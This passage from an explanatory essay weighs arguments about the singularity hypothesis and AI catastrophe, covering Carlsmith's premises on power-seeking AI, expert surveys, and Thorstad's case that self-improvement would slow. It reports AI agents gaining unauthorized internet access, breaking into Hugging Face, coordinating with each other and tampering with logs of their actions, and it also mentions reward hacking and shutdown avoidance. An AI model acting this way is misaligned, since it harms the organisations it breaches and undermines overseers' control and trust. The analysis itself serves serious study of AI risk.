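Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for arguments that make an outcome look unlikely by listing many steps it must go through. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. By Silver's numbers, he then had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

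Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. The first is failing to use conditional probabilities, or not adjusting them enough. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, but forecasters find that hard to take into account before the victories have happened. The second is overlooking other routes to the same result. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page on the subject, notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the party convention.

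The third mistake is that people avoid extreme probabilities. If an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and consists of ten equally likely steps, each step must have a probability of almost 98 percent. Few people would be that confident ten times in a row, and someone who cautiously said 80 percent each time would get 11 percent for the whole event. A sceptic who wanted a lower number could get one by listing more steps.

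Others defend the method. Yudkowsky's post also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest, and that he would like to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Another complained that the name leaves it unclear whether the fallacy is breaking an event into stages or making particular mistakes while doing so. It can only be the second, since the multiplication rule is a theorem.

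One failed forecast is also weak evidence against a method. Arbital concedes that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start. But Silver's implied view of how Trump would do after winning four times looks wrong.

Winfield could make the stronger reply that every detail in a story needs its own support, as Yudkowsky himself insists in his writing on privileged hypotheses. The two positions are compatible if people keep track of which event they are estimating. "An AI improves itself, consumes resources and resists being switched off" is a particular story, and each added clause makes it less likely. "AI causes a catastrophe" covers that story and all the others, so it is at least as likely as any of them. Winfield's list applies only to the particular story. A defender who wants a higher probability has to describe the other routes to catastrophe and give evidence for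 them too.

Defenders can make the opposite mistake. Anyone can make the total probability look alarming by listing twenty routes to catastrophe and giving each a modest probability. The experiments on diagnosis showed that people judge an outcome more probable when somebody spells out the ways it could happen.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, made the best-known attempt to do the multiplication properly. He wrote his report in April 2021 while at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. The report asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the question into six premises, each conditional on the ones before.

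| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do so but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
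| Some of the systems in use seek power and do very serious harm, for example over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. Such a change doesn't take much. Raising the probabilities of only the third and fifth premises from 40 to 60 percent each brings the total to almost 12 percent. Measured in bits, as in the Largeville murder example, going from 5 to 10 percent takes about one bit of evidence.

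Carlsmith calls the figure subjective and highly unstable, and says his main aim is to set out the argument so that people can disagree with it productively. Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did so in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He agrees that the risk is at least 5 percent but thinks that number is much too low. Two people who know the same arguments can therefore reach very different estimates, and neither estimate is evidence in the way that a witness's description of a murderer is. The table is mainly useful for showing critics where to object. Someone who thinks it will be easy to build AI that doesn't seek power can lower the third figure and see how the total changes.

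Nothing in the table requires recursive self-improvement. Carlsmith says he emphasizes it, and very rapid progress in general, less than some other writers do. Someone who is sure that Good was wrong about the intelligence explosion could still accept all six premises.

### "Mere logical possibility"

The viewpoint in Communications of the ACM objects to the lack of evidence more directly than Winfield did. It says that much, if not all, of the argument for existential risk from superintelligence "seems to rest on mere logical possibility". Many threats are logically possible, and the article argues that people need a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of the science behind it before responding to one. It maintains that they have both for climate change and CRISPR gene editing, but not for superintelligence.

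The article was published after DeepMind's program had beaten the world champion at Go, and it gives specific reasons to doubt that such successes were leading to superintelligence. Almost all of the advances had come from training on large collections of labelled examples, which are unavailable for most problems. The advances were in narrow tasks such as recognising images, not in learning that needs complex reasoning. Progress was irregular rather than exponential, and none of the programs were improving themselves in the way Good had imagined. Scientists had mapped the whole nervous system of a nematode worm by 2006 but still understood little about its very simple brain, so copying a human brain did not look like a shortcut.

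This was largely fair as a description of AI at the time. It is also a good reply to Kurzweil, who treated the steady growth of computing power as a sign that intelligence would grow with it. But the phrase "mere logical possibility" fits a teapot orbiting the Sun better than it fits human-level AI. A defender could point to human brains as working examples, to large companies trying to build such machines, and to a reason for expecting progress to speed up once machines do the research. That is some evidence, though much less than there is for climate change. The article's own preferred danger, that automation might eliminate up to half of the jobs in some Western economies over the next few decades, was also a long-range forecast.

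Russell complains that sceptics have not explained why superintelligent machines would necessarily remain under human control, or why people will never build them. The complaint is reasonable against anyone who says that the risk is zero, but it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side when the charge is privileging the hypothesis. Sceptics don't have to refute the hypothesis before they decline to pursue it, just as the police don't have to explain why Mortimer Snodgrass is innocent before they decline to investigate him.

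### What AI researchers think

According to the same viewpoint, most leading AI researchers thought a singularity was extremely unlikely, at least in the foreseeable future. Survey results are more mixed.

In the best-known early survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts for predictions, while warning that such predictions tend to land about 25 years ahead regardless of when they are made. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the highly cited AI researchers who responded saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity overall. However, *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that people who think a subject is silly may not fill in questionnaires about it. It adds that only 31 percent of those invited responded, and that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences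 that the survey's creators had run.

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, ran a rival survey and reported that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. He had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. About two-thirds of the respondents chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni took to mean beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell was one of those respondents, and he was very worried about superintelligence.

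*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked researchers directly about an intelligence explosion, which neither of the other two surveys did. Researchers rated the argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. Their answers varied widely: 12 percent thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct (a probability above 80 percent), 17 percent thought it likely, 21 percent gave it about even odds, 24 percent thought it unlikely and 26 percent thought it quite unlikely.

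A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), repeated the question, and the median answer was again between 41 and 60 percent. Respondents thought a sudden explosion was less likely. Asked to imagine that machines had become able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years later, and a 60 percent chance that it would be thirty years later. These results were close to those from 2016, although AI had changed a great deal since then.

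The question about the argument is also conditional on AI already doing nearly all the research, so a researcher who expected that to take two hundred years could still call the argument correct. The surveys therefore don't refute the viewpoint's claim about the foreseeable future. But half the field gave the argument even odds or better, which would be strange if it described only a logical possibility.

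*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), one of two newer and smaller studies, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those emailed. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43 percent that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or perhaps only worried people bother to learn them.

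For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But in 16 interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints, such as a shortage of computing power. People at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. One interviewee said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have reasons to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

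The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many are on each side.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the argument over whether there was any evidence for the singularity hypothesis comes from treating three claims as one: that AI will surpass people at many intellectual tasks, that AI progress will be self-reinforcing and accelerate, and that this will end in catastrophe. Evidence for the first claim gives only limited support to the other two.

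The first claim already had good support in 2014, and anyone who called it a fantasy then was wrong. Computers had beaten the best humans at chess, human brains showed that general intelligence was physically possible, and machine learning was improving quickly. It was still unclear whether or when AI would master work that needs broad reasoning. As of late 2026, it has mastered a lot of that work. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them and complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that took seconds. The systems have also found better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety. They still cheat on some tasks and fail at others, including some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

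The second claim had much less support. In 2014 it rested mainly on Good's observation that designing machines is an intellectual task, and on attempts by Chalmers and Bostrom to make his argument more precise. No AI was doing a significant share of AI research, so there was nothing to measure. Bales and colleagues reviewed the later philosophical work and still found that neither side had made a fully convincing case. Winfield's accusation has more force here, but it still doesn't quite fit. Once AI does AI research, progress can speed up, stay about the same or slow down as the easy discoveries run out. Good had given a reason to take a speed-up seriously, but not enough reason to expect one, let alone to expect machines to go from human level to superintelligence in a few months.

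The evidence has since become far more direct, because AI is now doing a growing share of the work. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They consider the evidence on whether diminishing returns or other constraints would stop one preliminary and mixed. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another is Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the panel that was so sceptical about an intelligence explosion in 2009. The hypothesis may still prove false, but now that such people are trying to measure it, nobody can reasonably say it was picked at random.

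The third claim depended almost entirely on argument in 2014. The central idea, instrumental convergence, is that a few subgoals help with almost any final goal. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems can use money and computers, and it can't prove anything while it is switched off, so it has a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. How far this applies to real machines is disputed. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that people have used to support instrumental convergence. Bales and colleagues point out that designers and training will shape the particular goals of future AI systems, and that what is useful for most conceivable goals may not be useful for those.

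Examples of AI going wrong in relevant ways came later. In 2016 researchers described a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but steered in circles collecting points, because its designers had rewarded it for scoring them. In a more serious case in 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, as Chan and colleagues recount.

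This is good evidence that AI systems can act outside their instructions and work together while doing so, which is part of Carlsmith's fourth premise. It is much weaker evidence for the fifth, because stealing information from one company falls far short of taking power from everyone. Chan and colleagues themselves call the effects of an intelligence explosion uncertain. AI might become superhuman in a few fields well before it does in general, which would give people more time to respond, and it could also speed up AI safety research.

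In 2014, the evidence justified some people in studying the possibility of catastrophe, but not in telling the public that catastrophe was likely. Musk tweeted only that AI was "potentially" more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but a reader who took this as a forecast would have been accepting the third claim on little more than the evidence for the first.

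## The case that self-improvement would slow down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad doubts that machines, once they had caught up with people, would grow more intelligent at an ever faster rate for long enough to leave people far behind. Many earlier critics had argued that general intelligence is a confused idea, or that AI would not reach the human level any time soon. Thorstad sets both objections aside and grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence.

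Thorstad argues that the growth assumed by the singularity hypothesis is unlikely on its face, though he doesn't call it physically impossible. He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown and argues that the best-known arguments for an explosion are too weak to outweigh them. In a 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", which is a milder criticism because an assumption can lack support and still be true.

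### Fast growth and lasting growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period (1, 2, 3, 4), and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor (1, 2, 4, 8). In hyperbolic growth, as in Yudkowsky's illustration, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took.

A quantity can grow in any of these ways for a while and then stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the hyperbolic trend and found that it reached infinity by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

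Measurements from the early part of a growth curve are a poor guide to where it will flatten. A common equation for growth under a ceiling K multiplies the exponential growth rate by (1 − A/K), where A is the current level. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the quantity grows 99 percent as fast as it would with no ceiling. Someone who measured AI progress for a few years could therefore find nearly exponential growth whether the ceiling was a hundred or a million times the present level.

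Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion must last because its defenders predict such a large change. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, for example, set the minimum for an explosion at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Summary*, a post about Thorstad's paper, asked why more than a few days of explosive growth would be necessary. Thorstad answered that a short burst would produce something like the population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when humans stop being the smartest agents in the world, even if growth after that is only exponential. Thorstad is right about what the singularity hypothesis has traditionally claimed, but nobody has shown that machines would need a thousandfold advantage to take control.

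### Bostrom's equation

The most explicit model that Thorstad attacks comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence.

Suppose that people supply a constant effort c and that the system's intelligence, I, doubles every 18 months, which Bostrom considers roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Anything that doubles at regular intervals grows in proportion to its size, so dI/dt = cI, where c = ln 2/18, or about 0.039 per month. Since the growth rate is effort divided by recalcitrance, and effort is fixed at c, recalcitrance must be 1/I. This means each further unit of intelligence gets easier to gain as the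 system improves.

Bostrom then lets the system work on itself, with an effort equal to its own intelligence. Total effort becomes c + I, which gives

dI/dt = (c + I) / (1/I) = I(c + I)

The clock starts when the system contributes as much as the people do, so that I = c. Dividing both sides by I(c + I) and integrating gives I/(c + I) = e^(ct)/2, and therefore

I = c·e^(ct) / (2 − e^(ct))

The system has doubled when e^(ct) reaches 4/3, after about 7.5 months. When e^(ct) reaches 2, at 18 months, the denominator is zero and I is infinite.

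| Months after the start | Growth from human effort alone | Growth with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 1.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 15 | 1.8 times | 8.2 times |
| 17 | 1.9 times | 25 times |
| 18 | 2 times | infinite |

Most of the explosion happens at the very end. The system passes a thousandfold improvement less than a day before the 18 months are up (Bostrom gives the time as 17.9 months).

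Bostrom offers this as an illustration, and it depends heavily on the assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. If the AI does all the work, optimization power is I. With recalcitrance of 1/I, dI/dt = I², and growth is hyperbolic. With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential, and it may be slow. If recalcitrance rises as the square root of I, intelligence grows only as the square of time, and if it rises in proportion to I, growth is linear. AI improves AI in all four cases, but only in the first does intelligence reach infinity in finite time. Thorstad's doubts rest mostly on reasons to think that improvement gets harder or that extra effort stops helping.

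### Is the claim extraordinary?

Thorstad starts from the rule that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. It is not enough to show that sustained hyperbolic growth in intelligence is possible, or that a few considerations point towards it. The rule is sound and follows from the same arithmetic as the Largeville murder example. But Thorstad doesn't say how low the prior probability is, so nobody can tell how much evidence would be enough.

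One commenter on *Summary* doubted that the claim is extraordinary. Work by David Roodman suggests that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the very long run, which the commenter regards as one of the more robust patterns in world history. In the commenter's view, it would not be strange for this pattern to continue, or for a very large increase in intelligence to be part of it.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes similar work by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer found that, over the last million years, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, so the number of people added each year was roughly proportional to the square of the population, as in Bostrom's equation. A larger population produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. This feedback continued as the population rose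 from a few million before farming to a few billion.

This is also the trend that von Foerster extended to infinity, so both sides can use it. Growth really was hyperbolic through something like a thousandfold increase, though over thousands of years rather than months. It stopped being hyperbolic because richer people chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer produced more people to invent things. AI systems might restore that link, since a company with more money can run more copies of them. This history makes an explosion less outlandish than Thorstad suggests, but it concerns populations and economies rather than single minds.

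### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. Most research seems to get harder in the same way after a while, so research productivity, the progress made with a fixed amount of effort, falls.

Thorstad's most important example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose 2020 study he cites, estimate that the research productivity behind it fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because the industry put far more labour and money into them. Drug research looks worse, since for every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.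 In farming, rich countries increased research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

The drug figures partly reflect the cost of regulation. Since 1962, American law has required companies to prove that a new drug works, and large trials would have become expensive even if ideas had stayed easy to find. But the pattern appears in enough fields that most defenders of an intelligence explosion accept it. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would not escape it, because the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them. He allows one exception. Human researchers also slow down because they have to learn more and more before they can contribute, and this may affect machines less because they are good at storing knowledge.

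The best reply is that progress can speed up even though each step is harder than the last. Thorstad had written in a blog post that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the one before, the pace of doubling will steadily slow. The paper avoids this claim, which the commenter on *Summary* calls a mistake because the amount of research the AI systems do may grow faster than the difficulty.

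Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes twelve months, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research AI can do per month. If each doubling needs 50 percent more research than the previous one, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and the total time for all later doublings stays within 48 months of the start. Growth is then hyperbolic, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the previous one, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress slows down. If each needs exactly twice as much, every doubling takes twelve months and growth is exponential.

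Economists' growth models contain the same contest. In the version that Ord sets out, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and progress follows

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With a fixed number of human researchers, any positive β makes progress slower than exponential. But if the researchers are AIs running on a fixed stock of computers C, more efficient software lets more of them run, so L = CA. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth is hyperbolic whenever λ exceeds β.

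The fall in chip research productivity is therefore less damaging to the singularity hypothesis than it sounds. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times under Moore's law while research effort rose eighteen-fold, an average increase in effort of only about 14 percent per doubling. If the research workforce had doubled each time chip capacity did, the doublings would have come faster and faster.

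That calculation is about chips, though, and improving AI software may get harder much more quickly. The 43 years of data also can't show that the requirement will stay at 14 percent for the next 20 doublings, and Thorstad's worry is about growth through many orders of magnitude. Ord agrees that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because faster or slower progress later can reverse the result. Falling research productivity is a good reason to ask for measurements of AI research itself, but it isn't enough to make an explosion improbable.

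### Bottlenecks

A process can run no faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad applies this to AI, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose a research project takes ten months, one of which is spent waiting for an experiment to run. If AI makes the other nine months of work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 months, which is about five times faster overall. If AI makes that work a hundred times faster, the project is about nine times faster. Even if AI does that work instantly, the experiment still takes a month, so the project is only ten times faster.

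Thorstad names several things that could slow self-improvement. Computer scientists have been improving search algorithms for a long time, and some may already be close to the best possible. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate a lot of energy. People may well learn to do these things faster, but he finds it implausible that they could make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight.

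Loosemore and Goertzel had tried to answer this objection in advance in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They went through a list of possible bottlenecks from the researcher Anders Sandberg and concluded that none was likely to matter much. That is a strong claim, since a single step that can't be sped up is enough to limit the gain. A better reply is that the share of the work that can't be sped up isn't fixed. Researchers who can think a hundred times faster can plan their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and learn more from each, though how far they can replace experiments with thought is unknown.

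Thorstad concludes that even one bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. His arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion, that a bottleneck limits how much faster progress can get. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human progress every year. This would create many of the dangers people associate with an explosion, even though the curve of progress would keep the same shape.

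Ord has also worked out a more precise version of the bottleneck argument. Bostrom's equation treats improvement as continuous, but in reality one AI system has to finish building the next before the next can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition because they add up to one year. Shrinking generation times aren't always enough, though, since 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on add up without limit. If there is any minimum generation time, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large each improvement is.

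There is almost certainly a minimum time that each round of self-improvement takes. According to Ord, an AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but improving the process for training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest of these kinds of improvement will probably run out soon if nothing else changes.

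This rules out the literal singularity in Yudkowsky's illustration, where successive doublings of computing speed took two years, one year, six months and so on. But if no generation could take less than a month, the first five doublings would still take just under four years, and speed would then double every month, growing another thousandfold in ten months. Ord thinks a likely course is exponential growth at human speed, then acceleration as AI takes over the research, then exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

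### Physical limits

Every growth process in nature is eventually limited by a shortage of resources or by the laws of physics. Thorstad's example is again Moore's law. Packing more transistors into the same space requires putting more energy through it, and too much energy overheats the chip. New factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects that engineers could once ignore begin to interfere. When Thorstad wrote, many forecasters thought that Moore's law would end within the decade, and most of the others thought it already had.

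A reader of *Summary* objected that if Thorstad meant that energy costs had risen faster than computing power, he was wrong. Thorstad pointed to the literature on removing heat from chips, and to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said that AGI would require a fundamental energy revolution. Neither of them mentioned that an energy shortage limits how many chips people can run but doesn't stop software from getting more out of each chip.

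Nearly everyone, including Chalmers and Bostrom, agrees that self-improvement has limits, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects intelligence to become infinite. People disagree about how high the limits are. The end of Moore's law doesn't settle that, because smaller transistors are only one way to improve AI. The brain runs on 20 watts, which suggests that today's hardware is far less efficient at thinking than physics allows.

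Self-improvement may hit ceilings lower than those set by the laws of physics. Ord lists several, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and gaps in the available training data. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these, far below a perfect mind. Defenders of the singularity hypothesis sometimes infer from very high physical limits that AI would get close to them, but that inference needs its own argument.

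### More computing power than ability

Thorstad argues that computers' abilities have not kept pace with the vast growth in their computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would believe. He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. If that pattern holds generally, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

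But a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another. Researchers usually rate chess and Go programs by Elo score, which Ord points out is logarithmic. An extra 400 points means ten times better odds of beating the same opponent. A program that gains 400 points every ten years is improving linearly by its Elo score and exponentially by its odds of winning, and both descriptions are equally correct.

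Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to suggest others that show consistent exponential growth. An obvious candidate now is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes on 50% of attempts. But Ord warns against reading too much into it, because an AI with an infinite time horizon might be perfectly reliable only at the kinds of task in the test, and could still lack the creativity to do other things.

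Bales and colleagues question, more basically, whether levels of intelligence can be multiplied at all. We can rank three students by their essays without being able to say that the best is twice as good as the worst. If intelligence is like that, "intelligence grew by 10 percent" has no clear meaning. This worry weakens Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, but it weakens Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments more, because they need intelligence to grow by particular proportions.

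One way to avoid this problem is to measure how much intellectual work AI can do instead of how intelligent it is. With twice as many computers, a company can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, however clever each copy is. The commenter who defended hyperbolic growth takes this approach. It would show that AI could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than humans, which is nearly as important for most practical purposes as being orders of magnitude smarter. The commenter accepts that it doesn't show anything will be that much smarter than humans.

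### Turing's computer

Thorstad also examines the arguments that defenders of the singularity hypothesis give for expecting an explosion. Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. An AI 10 percent more intelligent than its designer could then design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. As evidence, Chalmers observes that although the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, the difference in what they designed was enormous, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance.

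Thorstad objects that Turing is a single case, and that he worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can agree that a little extra ability produced large advances in the 1930s and 1940s and still expect it to produce smaller ones later. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. If we compare design ability alone, it is hard to see why the gap between Turing and an average person counts as small.

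Both objections are good, and the Turing example can't support a claim about what always happens. But Bales and colleagues think the thesis is "less outlandish than it may at first seem", because it can be true indirectly. A 10 percent improvement in one system might give human engineers ideas for improving a different system that is better at designing AI, though that could take years of trial and error. The thesis also needs to hold only until AI reaches superintelligence. Such a slow and uncertain process would be far from Bostrom's 18 months, so this defence keeps the thesis but concedes much of the claim that progress would be explosive.

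### Bostrom's reading of Moore's law

Bostrom gives more reasons than Chalmers, and Thorstad addresses them all. Several describe plausible improvements that have no obvious connection with an explosion, such as a newly built AI running on more hardware or reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad remarks that humanity already has that library and has gained only limited benefit from it. Other reasons, such as the suggestion that one clever insight in software might produce superintelligence in a single leap, seem to Thorstad to restate the hope without giving evidence for it.

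Readers sympathetic to Bostrom had noticed similar problems. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant asked why an AI that could read extremely fast would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. As the question implied, developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models could do a researcher's job, so reading it could no longer cause a sudden improvement once they reached that level.

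Bostrom relies on Moore's law to justify falling recalcitrance. Thorstad objects that this would require machine intelligence to have doubled every 18 months while human effort stayed constant. Hardware doubled at that rate, but intelligence did not, and the effort rose eighteen-fold. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's own model would not produce even exponential growth.

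Thorstad is right that the effort was not constant, but this matters less than he thinks. The eighteen-fold rise was in the effort needed for each doubling, whereas recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed for each unit. Chip capacity doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, so both capacity and the number of units added each year grew about three million times. Effort rose only eighteen-fold, so recalcitrance per unit fell by a factor of roughly 165,000, which means it fell approximately as 1/I^0.8 rather than as 1/I. If the AI does all the work, the equation becomes dI/dt = I^1.8, and intelligence still reaches infinity at a finite date.

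The objection that hardware isn't intelligence is much stronger. If each doubling of hardware adds only one fixed step of ability, the effort needed for each step has risen eighteen-fold, as Thorstad says. Progress then slows down if research output also grows by only a fixed step with each doubling, but speeds up if output doubles because twice as many copies of the AI are at work. Neither Bostrom nor Thorstad had data on which is closer to the truth, because no AI was doing research when Bostrom wrote in 2014, and very little was when Thorstad wrote.

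### If growth does slow down

Thorstad has held to his position. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025, he acknowledges that some researchers have built models that challenge his argument. More often, he says, people now tell him that they only ever believed in a "weak" singularity hypothesis, in which AI improves until it matches humans, with no acceleration and no thousandfold advantage. He complains that this is an entirely different claim, and that nobody should use the word "weak" to back away from what they said before.

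That is a fair point about intellectual honesty, but it is less useful as a guide to risk, because a more modest claim might be both true and alarming. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to recent philosophical criticism, argues for such a claim. It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but maintains that recursive self-improvement could credibly change AI's abilities enough in a short time to matter for safety.

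Some arguments for catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's, need no explosion at all. Thorstad commends them for that, but thinks that they face three hurdles.

If AI becomes powerful slowly, rivals have time to catch up, so a single system is less likely to get so far ahead that it dominates the world. People also have time to learn how the systems behave and to respond. But a catastrophe may not require a single dominant system. Bales and colleagues note that software is easy to copy, so the number of capable AIs could quickly become very large, and they might take considerable power if they cooperated. People might also hand over power voluntarily, as an army does when it lets AI control its drones.

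An existential catastrophe would also take a great deal of power. Bostrom's superintelligence is so capable that few people doubt it could destroy humanity if it tried. Carlsmith relies on more ordinary powers, such as hacking, money, persuasion and access to weapons. Thorstad replies that even someone who set off every existing nuclear weapon in an attempt to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. An AI that crashed the financial system or misfired some missiles would therefore not come close. In the interview, he asks anyone who drops the singularity but still expects AI to have enormous powers to explain where those powers would come from. This is probably his best point against the slower scenarios. The powers might come from large numbers of AIs or from people voluntarily handing over control, but nobody has shown in comparable detail how either would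 lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control.

The last hurdle is showing that the danger is urgent. If it is far away, safety work done now may be useless by the time the danger arrives, just as methods for making the rule-based programs of the 1980s safe would do little for today's neural networks. Later generations will know more and probably be richer, so it might be better to leave the problem to them and spend the money on extreme poverty. But urgency depends on when powerful AI arrives, and Thorstad's argument is about how fast it would improve afterwards. An AI that matched human researchers in 2030 and then improved steadily rather than explosively would still be a problem for people alive today.

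## Forecasts and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Since Thorstad wrote, forecasters have included diminishing returns in their models as a number they try to estimate. In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much their own systems help with AI research.

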